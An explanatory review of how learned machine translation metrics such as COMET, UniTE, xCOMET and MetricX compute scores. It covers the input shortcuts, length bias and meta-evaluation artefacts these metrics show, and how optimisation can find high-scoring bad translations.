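# Input-Format Shortcuts and Artefacts in Learned Machine Translation Metrics

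## How a learned metric turns three texts into a score

A machine translation metric is a program that grades translations. Developers use metrics to compare translation systems, to pick the best of several candidate translations and to supply the reward when they train a system further. Older metrics count the words that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. Learned metrics, which took the lead around 2020, are neural networks trained on human ratings of past translations to predict the rating a new one would get. They agree with human judges much better than word counts do. But like all statistical learning models, they can predict ratings accurately from anything in their input that tends to accompany good ratings, even if it has nothing to do with translation quality.

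*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the input of MetricX-25, a learned metric from Google, with an example. The source is the Czech sentence "Připadalo mi, že na mě dýchnul závan z hrobu", which describes a feeling like a breath of air from a tomb. The reference is a human translation, "It was like having felt a draught from a grave". The hypothesis is a machine translation that differs from the reference only in having "draft" for "draught".

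BLEU, a word-overlap metric introduced in 2002 and the standard one for two decades, compares only the two English sentences. It calculates the shares of the hypothesis's single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of these four shares, and multiplies it by a penalty if the hypothesis is too short (Stap, 2025, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*). A clipping rule stops a hypothesis from earning credit more than once for a phrase that occurs once in the reference. Each sentence here has eleven words, counting the full stop as a word. The shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, no length penalty applies, and the score is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

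Replacing "draft" with "drill" leaves the score at 0.70, because BLEU detects only that one word doesn't match. An invented alternative, "I felt as if a breath of air had reached me from the tomb", shares no two consecutive words with the reference, so plain BLEU gives it zero, though it is arguably closer to the Czech than the reference is.

A learned metric instead converts the texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes these through the layers of a network, which outputs a single number. If the network scores "drill" and "draft" differently, the difference comes from regularities in the ratings it learned from and in the text used to train its underlying language model, not from a rule someone wrote that "drill" is worse.

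Learned metrics differ in which texts they take as input. Reference-based metrics compare the hypothesis with a reference, and some also use the source. Quality estimation (QE) scores the hypothesis from the source alone, so it works on text that no human has translated. A hybrid metric is a single network that accepts the hypothesis with the source, the reference or both.

### The human ratings behind the number

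Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect human judgements of the systems entered. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives the whole translation one score from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers usually rescale each rater's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower and more exact. Professional translators mark each error in the text and label it with a category and a severity, and a weighted count of the errors determines the score. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a minor error counts as 1 point, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 10. If the total e is below 25, the score is (25 − e)/25; otherwise it is 0. If the only error a translator marked in the example was "draft", as a minor error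 because British English uses "draught", the score would be 24/25, or 0.96.

There are far more DA ratings than MQM ratings. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) reports over two million raw DA ratings from 2015 to 2021, in 40 language pairs. The team had about 114,000 MQM ratings to train on, and the WMT collections of these covered three language pairs. Their best results came from training on DA first and then on MQM.

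Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings it did not train on, a process called meta-evaluation. They check whether the metric ranks individual translations (the segment level) and whole translation systems (the system level) in the same order as the raters do.

The official segment-level statistic at WMT in 2019 was a variant of Kendall's tau, calculated from pairs of translations of the same source that the raters scored clearly differently. Tau is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the raters' order and D is the number that it reverses or ties. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, reported a tau of 0.248 for BLEU on English-to-German translations and 0.398 for a version of COMET, their learned metric, trained on 12,000 MQM-rated segments. This means that BLEU put 62 per cent of the pairs in the right order and COMET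 70 per cent. From German into English, BLEU had a tau of 0.053 and the same version of COMET had 0.207, so BLEU ordered about 53 per cent of the pairs correctly, little better than chance, and COMET about 60 per cent.

### Separate encoding: COMET

COMET begins with an encoder, a multilingual language model called XLM-RoBERTa that had already trained on text in many languages. The encoder processes the source, the hypothesis and the reference one at a time. For every word piece, COMET mixes the outputs of the encoder's layers with learned weights, and it then averages over all the word pieces of the text. Each text ends up as one vector of fixed length: s for the source, h for the hypothesis, r for the reference. Only now do the three meet, in a longer vector:

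x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The sign ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication of two vectors, and the bars denote their element-by-element absolute difference. A small feed-forward network, the regression layer, turns x into the score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error between this score and the human score.

The source vector s appears in this list only in combination with h, while h and r also appear alone. Rei and colleagues tried adding s by itself, which helped in 8 of 18 language pairs, with an average gain in tau of 0.0009 across those 8. They left it out on the intuition that the most important information comes from the reference, and they cited earlier work that had found the vectors of different languages to be poorly aligned with one another.

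A toy example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows what the list allows. Real COMET vectors have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the hypothesis matches the reference word for word, so h and r are both (0.6, 0.8). We can pair them first with the source they translate, at (0.5, 0.7), and then with an unrelated source, at (−0.8, 0.2).

| Part of x | With the matching source | With the unrelated source |
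|---|---|---|
| h | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| r | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| product of h and r | (0.36, 0.64) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| absolute difference of h and r | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| product of h and s | (0.30, 0.56) | (−0.48, 0.16) |
| absolute difference of h and s | (0.1, 0.1) | (1.4, 0.6) |

Eight of the twelve numbers stay the same whatever the source is, and the difference between hypothesis and reference is zero in both columns. A scoring rule that starts from 1 and subtracts the hypothesis–reference differences therefore returns 1 in both cases, even though one "translation" has nothing to do with its source. A second rule that also subtracts half of the hypothesis–source differences returns 0.9 for the matching source and 0 for the unrelated one. Training could lead the regression layer to approximate either rule.

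The first rule would be a shortcut, because it relies on a feature of the input that predicts human scores in the training data but is not translation quality. There are two reasons to expect training to favour it. In the rated data, the reference almost always translates its source correctly, so a hypothesis close to the reference almost always suits the source too, and the network loses little accuracy by ignoring the source. The hypothesis and reference are also in the same language, which makes their vectors easier to compare.

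None of this proves that a trained COMET uses the shortcut, and the original experiments contain some evidence against the strongest form of the suspicion. Rei and colleagues trained a COMET variant that ranks translations by their distance from the source and the reference, once with the source and once without. On four language pairs with English as the source language, including the source raised tau by between 0.024 and 0.051. (The gains into English were larger, but the comparison is less clear because the variant without the source had no English in its training data.) However, that variant has no regression layer, and an average gain on ordinary translations does not show what happens when source and reference disagree. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) later suggested that reference-based metrics may in some cases largely ignore the source.

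### Joint encoding: UniTE, xCOMET and MetricX

The other approach is to join the texts into one sequence before the encoder processes them. *UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this so that one network can serve every kind of evaluation. Its input is the hypothesis followed by the reference, the source, or the source and then the reference. In every layer, the encoder's attention mechanism lets the representation of each word piece draw on those of word pieces in all the texts. The representation of "draft" can therefore draw directly on those of "draught" and "závan", whereas COMET compares only whole-sentence averages.

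The difference may matter for small errors. In *The Inside Story*, Rei and colleagues computed which words in a translation contributed most to its score and checked whether those words were the mistranslated ones. The method worked less well on COMET than on UniTE for errors in negation, names and numbers. They hypothesize that an encoder that processes each sentence separately gives similar representations to, for example, two different numbers, and that attention between the texts exposes such local mismatches.

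Joining the texts does not guarantee that the source has much effect on the score, though. Wan and colleagues found that when all three texts were present, interaction between hypothesis and source made UniTE's scores agree less well with human ratings. The underlying language models had been trained on at most two segments at a time, and three were a poor fit. One of their remedies was a mask that blocks attention from the hypothesis to the source within a layer, so the two can influence each other only indirectly, in higher layers.

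xCOMET has the same three input modes, and when a reference is available it runs all of them. Its final score is a weighted sum. The run with the source alone gets a weight of 1/9, the run with the reference alone 1/3, the run with both 1/3, and the remaining 2/9 goes to an MQM score that xCOMET derives from the errors it has marked in the translation. Here the lower standing of the source is an explicit choice of the designers, who report that unequal weights can give better results than equal ones.

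MetricX labels each text with an ordinary word. In the 2023 version, "candidate:" precedes the hypothesis and "reference:" precedes the reference. In the QE version, "source:" replaces "reference:". The score is the value that the language model assigns to one vocabulary entry at its first output step. The developers picked an arbitrary unused entry and trained this value to equal the quality score.

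MetricX became a hybrid in its 2024 version. A copy of its prediction code on Hugging Face builds one string with the source first, the candidate second and, outside QE mode, the reference last. MetricX-25 adds the language names. For the Czech example, the labels are "Czech source:", "English (United Kingdom) reference:" and "English (United Kingdom) translation:", and a last line gives the type of score, "Score type: MQM". Juraska and colleagues added the language names to help the metric with text that is rightly left in the source language, and with translation between dialects, where a good candidate may look largely untranslated.

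A jointly encoded metric can learn the same shortcut, because attention makes identical word pieces in two texts easy to match. It does not need a difference vector that drops to zero when hypothesis and reference coincide. Whether it learns the shortcut in training is again uncertain, and a result from MetricX gives reason not to assume that it does. In 2023, Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX, when trained on human ratings alone, did not reliably score a copy of the reference above a machine translation. It needed synthetic training examples to learn this.

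### Why the training data invite shortcuts

Human raters at WMT judge the output of working translation systems, which is mostly fluent, complete and in the right language. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that trained metrics learn from a limited amount of data, usually valid translations, and that COMET's training data probably contains no empty hypotheses with the score of 0 that a human would give them. Guerreiro and colleagues make a similar point about MQM data, in which critical errors are so rare that metrics may handle them badly. A network can therefore fit such ratings equally well without checking that the hypothesis exists or is in the language the user asked for.

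Human ratings also differ in what raters compared each translation with. In the DA campaigns up to 2018, they judged it against the reference, as Juraska and colleagues point out in *MetricX-23*, whereas MQM raters and many later DA raters worked from the source. The older scores therefore came close to measuring similarity to the reference. The MetricX developers suspected that the ratings from these years were a poor signal and tried leaving them out, but agreement with human ratings fell slightly, so they put the data back.

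Some patterns in the scores don't depend on the individual translation. Zouhar and colleagues averaged the DA scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each translation direction in WMT data up to 2023. The averages range from 0.51 (German to Czech) to 0.91 (Hindi to Bengali), partly because stronger systems entered for some directions than for others. A network that recognises the two languages can therefore make a fair estimate of the score without comparing what the texts mean.

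To test whether this carries over into the metric, they trained COMET again without the lowest-scoring quarter of the English-to-German examples. Its average score for the same English-to-German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. When they removed the highest-scoring quarter instead, the average fell to 0.765. They made the same two changes to the English-to-Chinese data, and the English-to-Chinese average went from 0.770 to 0.789 without the lowest-scoring quarter and to 0.751 without the highest. These shifts are small, but differences between competing systems are often small too.

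A shortcut does no visible harm as long as the feature it relies on correlates with translation quality. Problems start with inputs where that correlation fails, such as a fluent sentence about something else or a correct translation in a different script. The result may be an artefact, a change in score caused by the form of the input rather than the quality of the translation.

WMT's meta-evaluation was unlikely to reveal that a metric relied on shortcuts. In the early 2020s, developers generally treated high agreement with human ratings as sufficient validation. Rei and colleagues supported COMET with record correlations, and Wan and colleagues did the same for UniTE. This standard was reasonable, given how poorly BLEU did on the same test. But the test ratings came from the same annual campaigns as the training ratings, with the same kind of fluent output and with references that matched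 their sources. Under those conditions, a shortcut that predicts scores in the training data will usually predict them in the test data too, which raises the correlation used to validate the metric.

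## How much a metric can predict from part of its input

Hiding part of the input can sometimes reveal a shortcut that measuring a metric's agreement with human ratings does not. To test a partial-input baseline, researchers delete the source or the translation from a set of rated translations, train a new model on what remains, and measure how well it predicts the ratings. When the source is deleted, the model cannot check that the translation has the right meaning, so any accuracy it achieves comes from other cues.

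Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, applied this test to QE. They found that a model could largely do the task from the source alone or the translation alone, and concluded that people had overstated the success of pretrained language models at QE. According to Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, they traced the problem partly to skewed ratings and statistical artefacts in the datasets. Most QE datasets of the time covered one domain, such as IT or life sciences, and used a translation system built for that domain, so most of the translations were good.

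Sun and colleagues also objected to labelling QE data with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), as many datasets did. HTER is roughly the share of a translation that an editor changes when correcting it. Sun and colleagues instead recommended a rating that reflects both fluency and faithfulness to the source, such as DA.

The method came from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. NLI researchers call the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis, a term that has a different meaning in translation evaluation. In 2018 several groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. The task is ill-defined without the premise, but the classifiers still beat chance because certain words were associated with particular answers. Elazar, Paranjape and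 colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were common in hypotheses that people had written to contradict a premise, and "instrument" and "touching" in hypotheses that followed from one. When they ran the experiment themselves on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, the best hypothesis-only model reached 61.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.4 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

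### Guessing difficulty from the source

A QE model that does well on the source alone is less clearly relying on a shortcut than an NLI model that does well on half its input, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. In *PreQuEL*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) deliberately built source-only models so that a customer could estimate how well a text would translate before paying for the translation. They argue that Sun and colleagues were wrong to treat strong source-only results as a fault in the data. For a fixed translation system, the source alone determines the output and therefore its quality. An ideal model could simulate the system internally, find its mistakes and score them without reading the translation.

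Their experiments used Wikipedia sentences with DA ratings, 7,000 per language pair for training. For comparison, they trained TransQuest, a leading QE system of the time, which reads both source and translation. They also tried adding machine translations scored by COMET to the training data. The figures are Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| Training data | Source only | Source and translation |
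|---|---|---|
| English to German, human ratings | 0.196 | 0.381 |
| English to German, with COMET-scored data added | 0.315 | 0.429 |
| Estonian to English, human ratings | 0.602 | 0.767 |

The source-only models reached between half and nearly four fifths of the full models' correlation. This comparison may slightly overstate their relative performance, since TransQuest did worse here than its developers had reported. Changing the labels, as Sun and colleagues had advised, weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. On English to German, the source-only model had a correlation of 0.322 with HTER and 0.196 with DA.

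These models seem to have learned something cruder than how to simulate the translation system, although a model could do that in principle. The human ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with sentence length, so longer sentences received slightly worse ratings. The model's predictions had a correlation of −0.29 with length, which exaggerated this real but weak tendency. The model also exaggerated the relationship between ratings and how common the word sequences in the source were.

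Human ratings for German and Chinese translations of the same English sentences were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, yet the predictions of the two source-only models, one for each language, had a correlation of 0.588. Each model predicted ratings for its own target language better than for the other, so it had learned more than which English sentences are generally hard to translate. But both models relied on that general difficulty far more than the ratings justified.

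Don-Yehiya and colleagues agree with Sun and colleagues that a QE metric should not ignore part of its input. They attribute the problem to the design of the WMT QE task, where all the translations in a dataset came from one system. With only one translation per source, a test cannot distinguish a metric that detects bad translations from one that detects difficult sentences. They propose training and testing on the output of several systems and including translations of unrelated sentences.

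### The sentinel metrics

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, found that the way the organisers of the WMT metrics task calculated agreement with the raters allowed this to happen, even though the task had several translations of every source, which should have prevented it. They built three deliberately incomplete metrics, called sentinels. One takes only the source as input, one only the reference, and one only the hypothesis, or "candidate".

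The source-only and reference-only sentinels do not receive the translation as input, so they give the same score to every translation of a sentence, including an empty one. The candidate-only sentinel can score grammar and fluency, which are part of quality, but cannot measure whether a fluent translation means the same as the source.

Apart from their inputs, the sentinels are ordinary learned metrics, built and trained much like COMET. Perrella and colleagues trained them on WMT data, with one pass over DA ratings from 2017 to 2020 and a second over MQM ratings. They then added the sentinels to the official WMT23 comparison, alongside the metrics that had taken part.

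The candidate-only sentinel came tenth of 33 in the segment-level ranking, with an average score of 0.626. COMET and BLEURT-20, another learned metric that uses a reference, both scored 0.622. The winner, an ensemble version of xCOMET, scored 0.697. The sentinel's lead of 0.004 over COMET is tiny, but a metric that cannot detect a wrong meaning should score well below COMET.

The average covers six figures, two for each of three translation directions. The two are Pearson's r and the share of translation pairs that the metric orders as the raters did, with credit for recognising ties. (The published averages match if r is first rescaled from its range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1.) COMET beats the candidate-only sentinel on pair ordering in all three directions, for example by 0.514 to 0.473 from Chinese into English, and has the higher r from Hebrew into English. The sentinel's overall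 lead comes entirely from r in the other two directions, where it has 0.580 to COMET's 0.396 from Chinese into English and 0.561 to 0.432 from English into German.

### Why pooling rewards guesses about difficulty

The two statistics disagree because WMT23 calculated r over the translations of all source sentences together. An invented example with two source sentences and three translation systems shows the effect.

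| Translation | Human score | Metric 1: guesses from the source | Metric 2: orders translations of one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, system A | 95 | 90 | 3 |
| Easy sentence, system B | 90 | 90 | 2 |
| Easy sentence, system C | 85 | 90 | 1 |
| Hard sentence, system A | 65 | 60 | 3 |
| Hard sentence, system B | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Hard sentence, system C | 55 | 60 | 1 |

Metric 1 gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it never distinguishes a better translation from a worse one. Its r over all six rows is still 0.96, because most of the variation in the human scores is between the two sentences. Metric 2 ranks the systems correctly for both sentences, but its r over all six rows is 0.26. Calculating r separately for each sentence and averaging gives 1 for metric 2 and 0 for metric 1, if a constant score counts as no correlation. Grouping the rows by system instead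 would not help, because every system translated both sentences and each group would still mix an easier sentence with a harder one.

Pair ordering seems unaffected by the problem because it compares translations of the same source. From Chinese into English, the source-only sentinel gets 0.240 on this statistic, which is what one would expect from a metric that scores every pair as a tie, since human raters tied 24 per cent of the pairs.

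In its early years, the WMT task compared translations only within a source, because raters ranked up to five translations of the same sentence. DA and MQM gave each translation its own score, which made pooling across sources possible. The organisers chose pooling in 2021 because they thought the other methods gave only a partial view. They used all the groupings in 2022 and returned to pooling in 2023.

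Perrella and colleagues recalculated the correlations with the translations grouped by source. These are some of their results from Chinese into English:

| Metric | r, all translations pooled | r, grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
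| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.378 | 0.371 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

A metric that never sees the translation beats COMET under pooling, but its score drops to zero under grouping. Grouping also lowers the candidate-only sentinel to the level of BLEU and raises GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that asks the language model GPT-4 to mark errors, from seventh place to joint first. GPT-4 was not trained specifically on these ratings, so it had less opportunity to learn the patterns that raise scores under pooling. BLEU, which has no training at all, also does better under grouping.

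Grouping removes the benefit of any feature that all translations of a source share, such as the source's topic or the number of names in it, but not the benefit of shortcuts that depend on the individual translation. From English into German, the candidate-only sentinel still has an r of 0.396 after grouping, against 0.538 for the xCOMET ensemble. Some of the sentinel's correlation must be legitimate, because translations of the same sentence differ in fluency and raters mark down the less fluent ones.

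Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping translations by source but acknowledge two limits. Grouping does not test whether a metric can tell if a translation is good in absolute terms, which matters to someone using the metric to filter a large collection of translated sentences. Each correlation is also based on only as many translations as there were systems.

### From a flawed test to a flawed metric

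These results show that the ratings contain shortcuts and that using them raises the pooled correlation, but not that COMET or MetricX uses them. A partial-input baseline is a separate model, and it learns the shortcuts because its input leaves it nothing else to learn. A metric trained on the whole input can also compare the texts, which may predict the ratings better.

Elazar and colleagues devised a test that can distinguish the two situations. They take a model trained on complete inputs and replace one part of an input with the same part of a random other example. In NLI, a random premise should be unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer becomes "neutral". They count how often the model's answer changes in cases where it was originally something other than "neutral". If the model ignores the premise, its answer will stay the same.

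On MNLI, where the hypothesis-only baseline is strong, the suspicion was justified, as models changed only 47 to 82 per cent of their answers. On SQuAD2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, a partial-input baseline reached 98.5 per cent, an even stronger sign of shortcuts in the data. Yet models trained on the complete input changed 98 to nearly 100 per cent of their answers. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a reason to test the full model, but it does not reliably predict the result.

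The swap test has a gap of its own, and it matters for translation metrics. A model that only counts the words two texts have in common would pass almost perfectly, since random pairs share few words. Passing rules out complete neglect of the swapped part, but the model may still be using it superficially. (Tests that replace the source or the reference of a translation metric follow the same logic.)

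For QE, Behnke and colleagues provide some evidence about full-input models. They trained MonoTransQuest, the version of TransQuest that won the WMT 2020 sentence-level QE task, on source and translation together, then tested it with one of the two removed. The data came from MLQE-PE, which covers more topics and languages in response to criticisms by Sun and colleagues. For English to German and English to Chinese, the model kept a good part of its performance with the translation alone. For Romanian to English, performance fell sharply when either text was removed. The Romanian data contained many fluent translations with the wrong meaning, which a model can detect only with both texts.

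Elazar and colleagues object to deleting part of the input at test time, because the model has never seen such an input and its behaviour may reflect the unfamiliar format. This objection is strongest where performance drops, as it did for Romanian. An unfamiliar format does not easily explain why performance stayed largely intact for German and Chinese, so those results still count as evidence that the model relies on the translation.

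The model may have learned this from the human ratings it was trained on. One of the researchers, a native speaker of German, went through 1,000 test translations and marked 145 as fluent but wrong in meaning. The instructions told raters to give such translations less than 70 points, yet more than half had received more, and the average rating was 81. One person's annotations are weak evidence for the exact figures, but if the pattern is real, a metric could agree better with the raters by also overrating fluent mistranslations. Behnke and colleagues tried four remedies, and the most successful was training on an additional task, telling good sentence pairs from artificially spoiled ones.

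For newer metrics, the best evidence in the sentinel study is indirect. From Chinese into English, the source-only sentinel's scores had a correlation of 0.750 with those of the xCOMET ensemble, 0.690 with those of MetricX-23 and 0.712 with those of its QE version, but only 0.540 with the human ratings. These metrics' scores therefore follow the apparent difficulty of the source more closely than the ratings do, just as the predictions of Don-Yehiya's models followed sentence length more closely than the ratings did.

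Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Human ratings are noisy, which lowers any metric's correlation with them, so even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly, though it might exceed 0.540. Perrella and colleagues point out that the sentinels also share their architecture, training objective and most of their data with these metrics. They also plotted scores against translation length. The xCOMET ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation of over 400 characters, although raters had judged many of these perfect or nearly so. But longer translations do contain more errors on average, and it is difficult to tell from ordinary test data how large the penalty should be.

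### Length bias in quality estimation

Separating the effect of length from that of quality requires long translations without errors. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used professionally corrected human translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as error-free. They took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and scored the first segment, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. If the text has no errors, its score should not change as it gets longer.

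The study tested two learned QE metrics, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi (a QE relative of COMET), and two methods that prompt a Gemini language model to find errors. It excluded documents of more than 500 tokens to stay within MetricX's input limit, so truncation cannot explain the results. The drop from one segment to five varied by language, as shown below on a 100-point scale.

| QE metric | Drop in score |
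|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| AutoMQM (Gemini 2.5 with worked examples) | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted directly | 1.8 to 8.5 |

MetricX-24 QE scored the five-segment text lower than the first segment alone in 80 per cent of 472 documents. Under MQM, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major error by 20.

How convincing this is depends on whether the translations were free of errors. Real mistakes could explain a drop of 8 points only if the four added segments contained two minor errors, which seems a lot for corrected professional work. AutoMQM's smallest drop, 1.7 points, would need only one minor error in nine or ten added segments, and a careful reader might well find that many. So the larger drops are good evidence of bias, but the smallest might reflect real errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that scores should decline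 somewhat in longer texts, but consider the observed decline far too large.

A second experiment kept the source fixed and varied the length of the translation. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rephrased each human translation five times. The researchers selected the two versions that reference-based MetricX scored best, if their scores were close but not nearly identical. They then kept only the pairs that two bilingual raters agreed were equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version better half the time.

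| QE metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a consistent preference for shorter translations, which overstates the results. The breakdown by length lists a little over 800 pairs from English and nearly 900 into English, so the standard error is roughly 1.7 percentage points. The averages of 56.0 and 60.4 per cent are clearly above one half, but the other two could easily be due to chance.

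Each language has fewer than about 100 pairs, and the results vary a lot between languages. CometKiwi rated the shorter English translation better in 75.7 per cent of the Japanese pairs, and in all of those where the lengths differed by more than 60 tokens, though there were only six. For translations from Portuguese, MetricX more often rated the longer one better when the lengths differed by 40 to 60 tokens, but there were only ten such pairs.

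The biases in the two experiments cause problems in different settings. A penalty for long sources affects all translations of a source about equally, so it mostly cancels out when someone chooses among them, and grouping by source would hide it. It does harm when a developer filters a training corpus by QE score and discards long, correct examples. A preference for shorter translations of the same source remains after grouping and can cause a system that selects among several candidates to choose a worse one.

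Zhang and colleagues attribute the length penalty to the training ratings. Longer texts in the MQM data are less often flawless, so length predicts errors, and MetricX has learned this correlation. A larger model did not help. In translations from English, the preference for the shorter version rose from 51.6 per cent in the smallest MetricX-24 to 54.7 per cent in the largest. Access to a reference reduced but did not eliminate the penalty in the first experiment, perhaps because a reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

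The proposed correction is to train the metric to predict error density, which is the error score divided by the segment's length, and to multiply by the length again when scoring. A version of MetricX trained this way produced scores distributed much more like the human ratings, and the decline in the first experiment was smaller for texts longer than three segments. However, if the metric predicts a small, constant error density for a perfect text, multiplying by length produces a penalty that grows with every added sentence.

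## Finding high-scoring bad translations by search and training

Partial-input baselines and length experiments score existing translations. In stress tests, researchers deliberately damage good text and check whether its score falls. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with truncated, reordered and repeated text. But such tests can only reveal weaknesses that someone thought of in advance. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers instead used an optimiser to search for high-scoring translations, then read what it had found. They gave it increasing freedom, first to choose among a translation system's outputs, then to edit those outputs word by word, and finally to change the system itself.

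### Choosing among samples: minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a source. The usual procedure, beam search, looks for the most probable one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for the translation with the highest expected score on some metric. Nobody has the correct translation at this stage, so other outputs of the same system stand in for references. For a source x, the chosen translation is

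h* = argmax_{h ∈ C} (1/|S|) Σ_{r ∈ S} u(x, h, r)

where C is the set of candidates, S the set of stand-in references and u the metric. In other words, each candidate gets its average score against all the stand-ins, and the highest average wins. A candidate with a wrong date can win if its wording suits the other samples slightly better and the metric deducts very little for the date.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this procedure to study COMET. They trained a German-to-English system and an English-to-German system, each on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 test sentences per direction, they randomly sampled 100 translations and used them as both C and S. They compared the translations selected using two versions of COMET with those selected using BLEU and chrF++,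 which counts shared character sequences and words.

In one German source, a musician named Green left his band in 1970. The procedure chose a translation with the right year when it used chrF++, but one with 1980 when it used COMET. To see how common such errors were, Amrhein and Sennrich used a script to compare the numbers in source and translation, then checked every mismatch by hand to exclude harmless ones such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

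| Metric used to choose | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version trained on DA | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version trained on MQM | 16.6% |

They compared people's names with the reference automatically, using the F1 score, which combines the share of reference names that appear in the translation with the share of the translation's names that appear in the reference. Into German, the DA version of COMET reached 54.2 per cent, compared with about 62.5 for BLEU and chrF++. Into English, the three were within about 2.5 points of one another, so the evidence is weaker for names than for numbers.

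The 16.6 per cent also overstates how badly the MQM version would do in ordinary use, because COMET was trained with human references and here it was given random samples instead. When Amrhein and Sennrich used the samples closest to real references, the MQM version's F1 score for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for translation into English, level with BLEU and chrF++. For translation into German, it rose from 77.1 to 86.0, still well below BLEU's 92.1 and chrF++'s 93.6.

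A more direct test again used the 100 samples as stand-in references and made a single change to a human translation. The table shows how much the DA version's score fell after that change.

| Change to the translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Another number | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Another name | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| Another noun | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| An unrelated sentence | 1.277 | 1.560 |

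A wrong noun therefore lowered the score five to nine times as much as a wrong number. Amrhein and Sennrich found even larger gaps when they changed single digits and letters, but that comparison is less fair because a noun with a wrong letter is usually a misspelling, while a number with a wrong digit still looks normal. When they used human references instead of the samples, all the deductions grew, and those for nouns were still much larger than those for numbers.

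COMET is somewhat sensitive to number errors. In a 2021 WMT test, it usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But the deduction is too small to outweigh the other differences that real candidates nearly always have.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to correct this by retraining the DA version. They took about 640,000 rated translations, added 61,000 copies with a damaged number or name, and lowered the rating of each copy by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, the average deduction for changes to numbers rose from 0.037 to 0.393, more than for nouns, while agreement with human ratings at the system level barely changed. The gains in MBR decoding were modest. For numbers, the retrained COMET overtook chrF++ but not BLEU for translation into English, and it stayed behind both for translation into German. Adding more synthetic examples did not help.

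Retraining also made the metric more lenient towards a different error, "translations" that merely copy the source. The deduction for these fell from 0.593 to 0.306 into English and from 1.449 to 0.852 into German. Amrhein and Sennrich explain the persistent weakness much as *The Inside Story* does, by proposing that COMET's encoder gives different numbers similar representations. They suspect that this comes from the encoder's original language-model training and that later training cannot easily undo it, but they did not test the idea.

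### Editing translations word by word

MBR decoding can only select from what the translation system produces. *Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) removed this limit with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. For each of 150 Czech sentences, the search started with 40 English translations, copied to make 2,000. In each of 300 rounds, the algorithm kept mostly high-scoring translations, spliced some of them together, and replaced, inserted or deleted words at random.

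In the search for weaknesses, the algorithm could draw new words from a general English word list. A result counted as adversarial if the optimised metric scored it higher than the best starting translation while UniTE, which was not used in the search, scored it lower.

| Metric optimised | Score rose | Score rose and UniTE's fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET with a reference | 128 of 150 | 57 of 150 |
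| COMET without a reference (QE) | 148 of 150 | 142 of 150 |
| BLEU | 150 of 150 | 113 of 150 |

The QE version tended to reward unusual words and invented names. For example, the correct "Model was killed by chef." became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier".

The counts are less reliable than the examples, because a change of 0.001 in each score was enough to qualify, UniTE's training data resemble COMET's, and nobody rated the results by hand. Still, the gap between 142 and 57 is wide, even though the two metrics agree about equally well with human ratings on ordinary translations.

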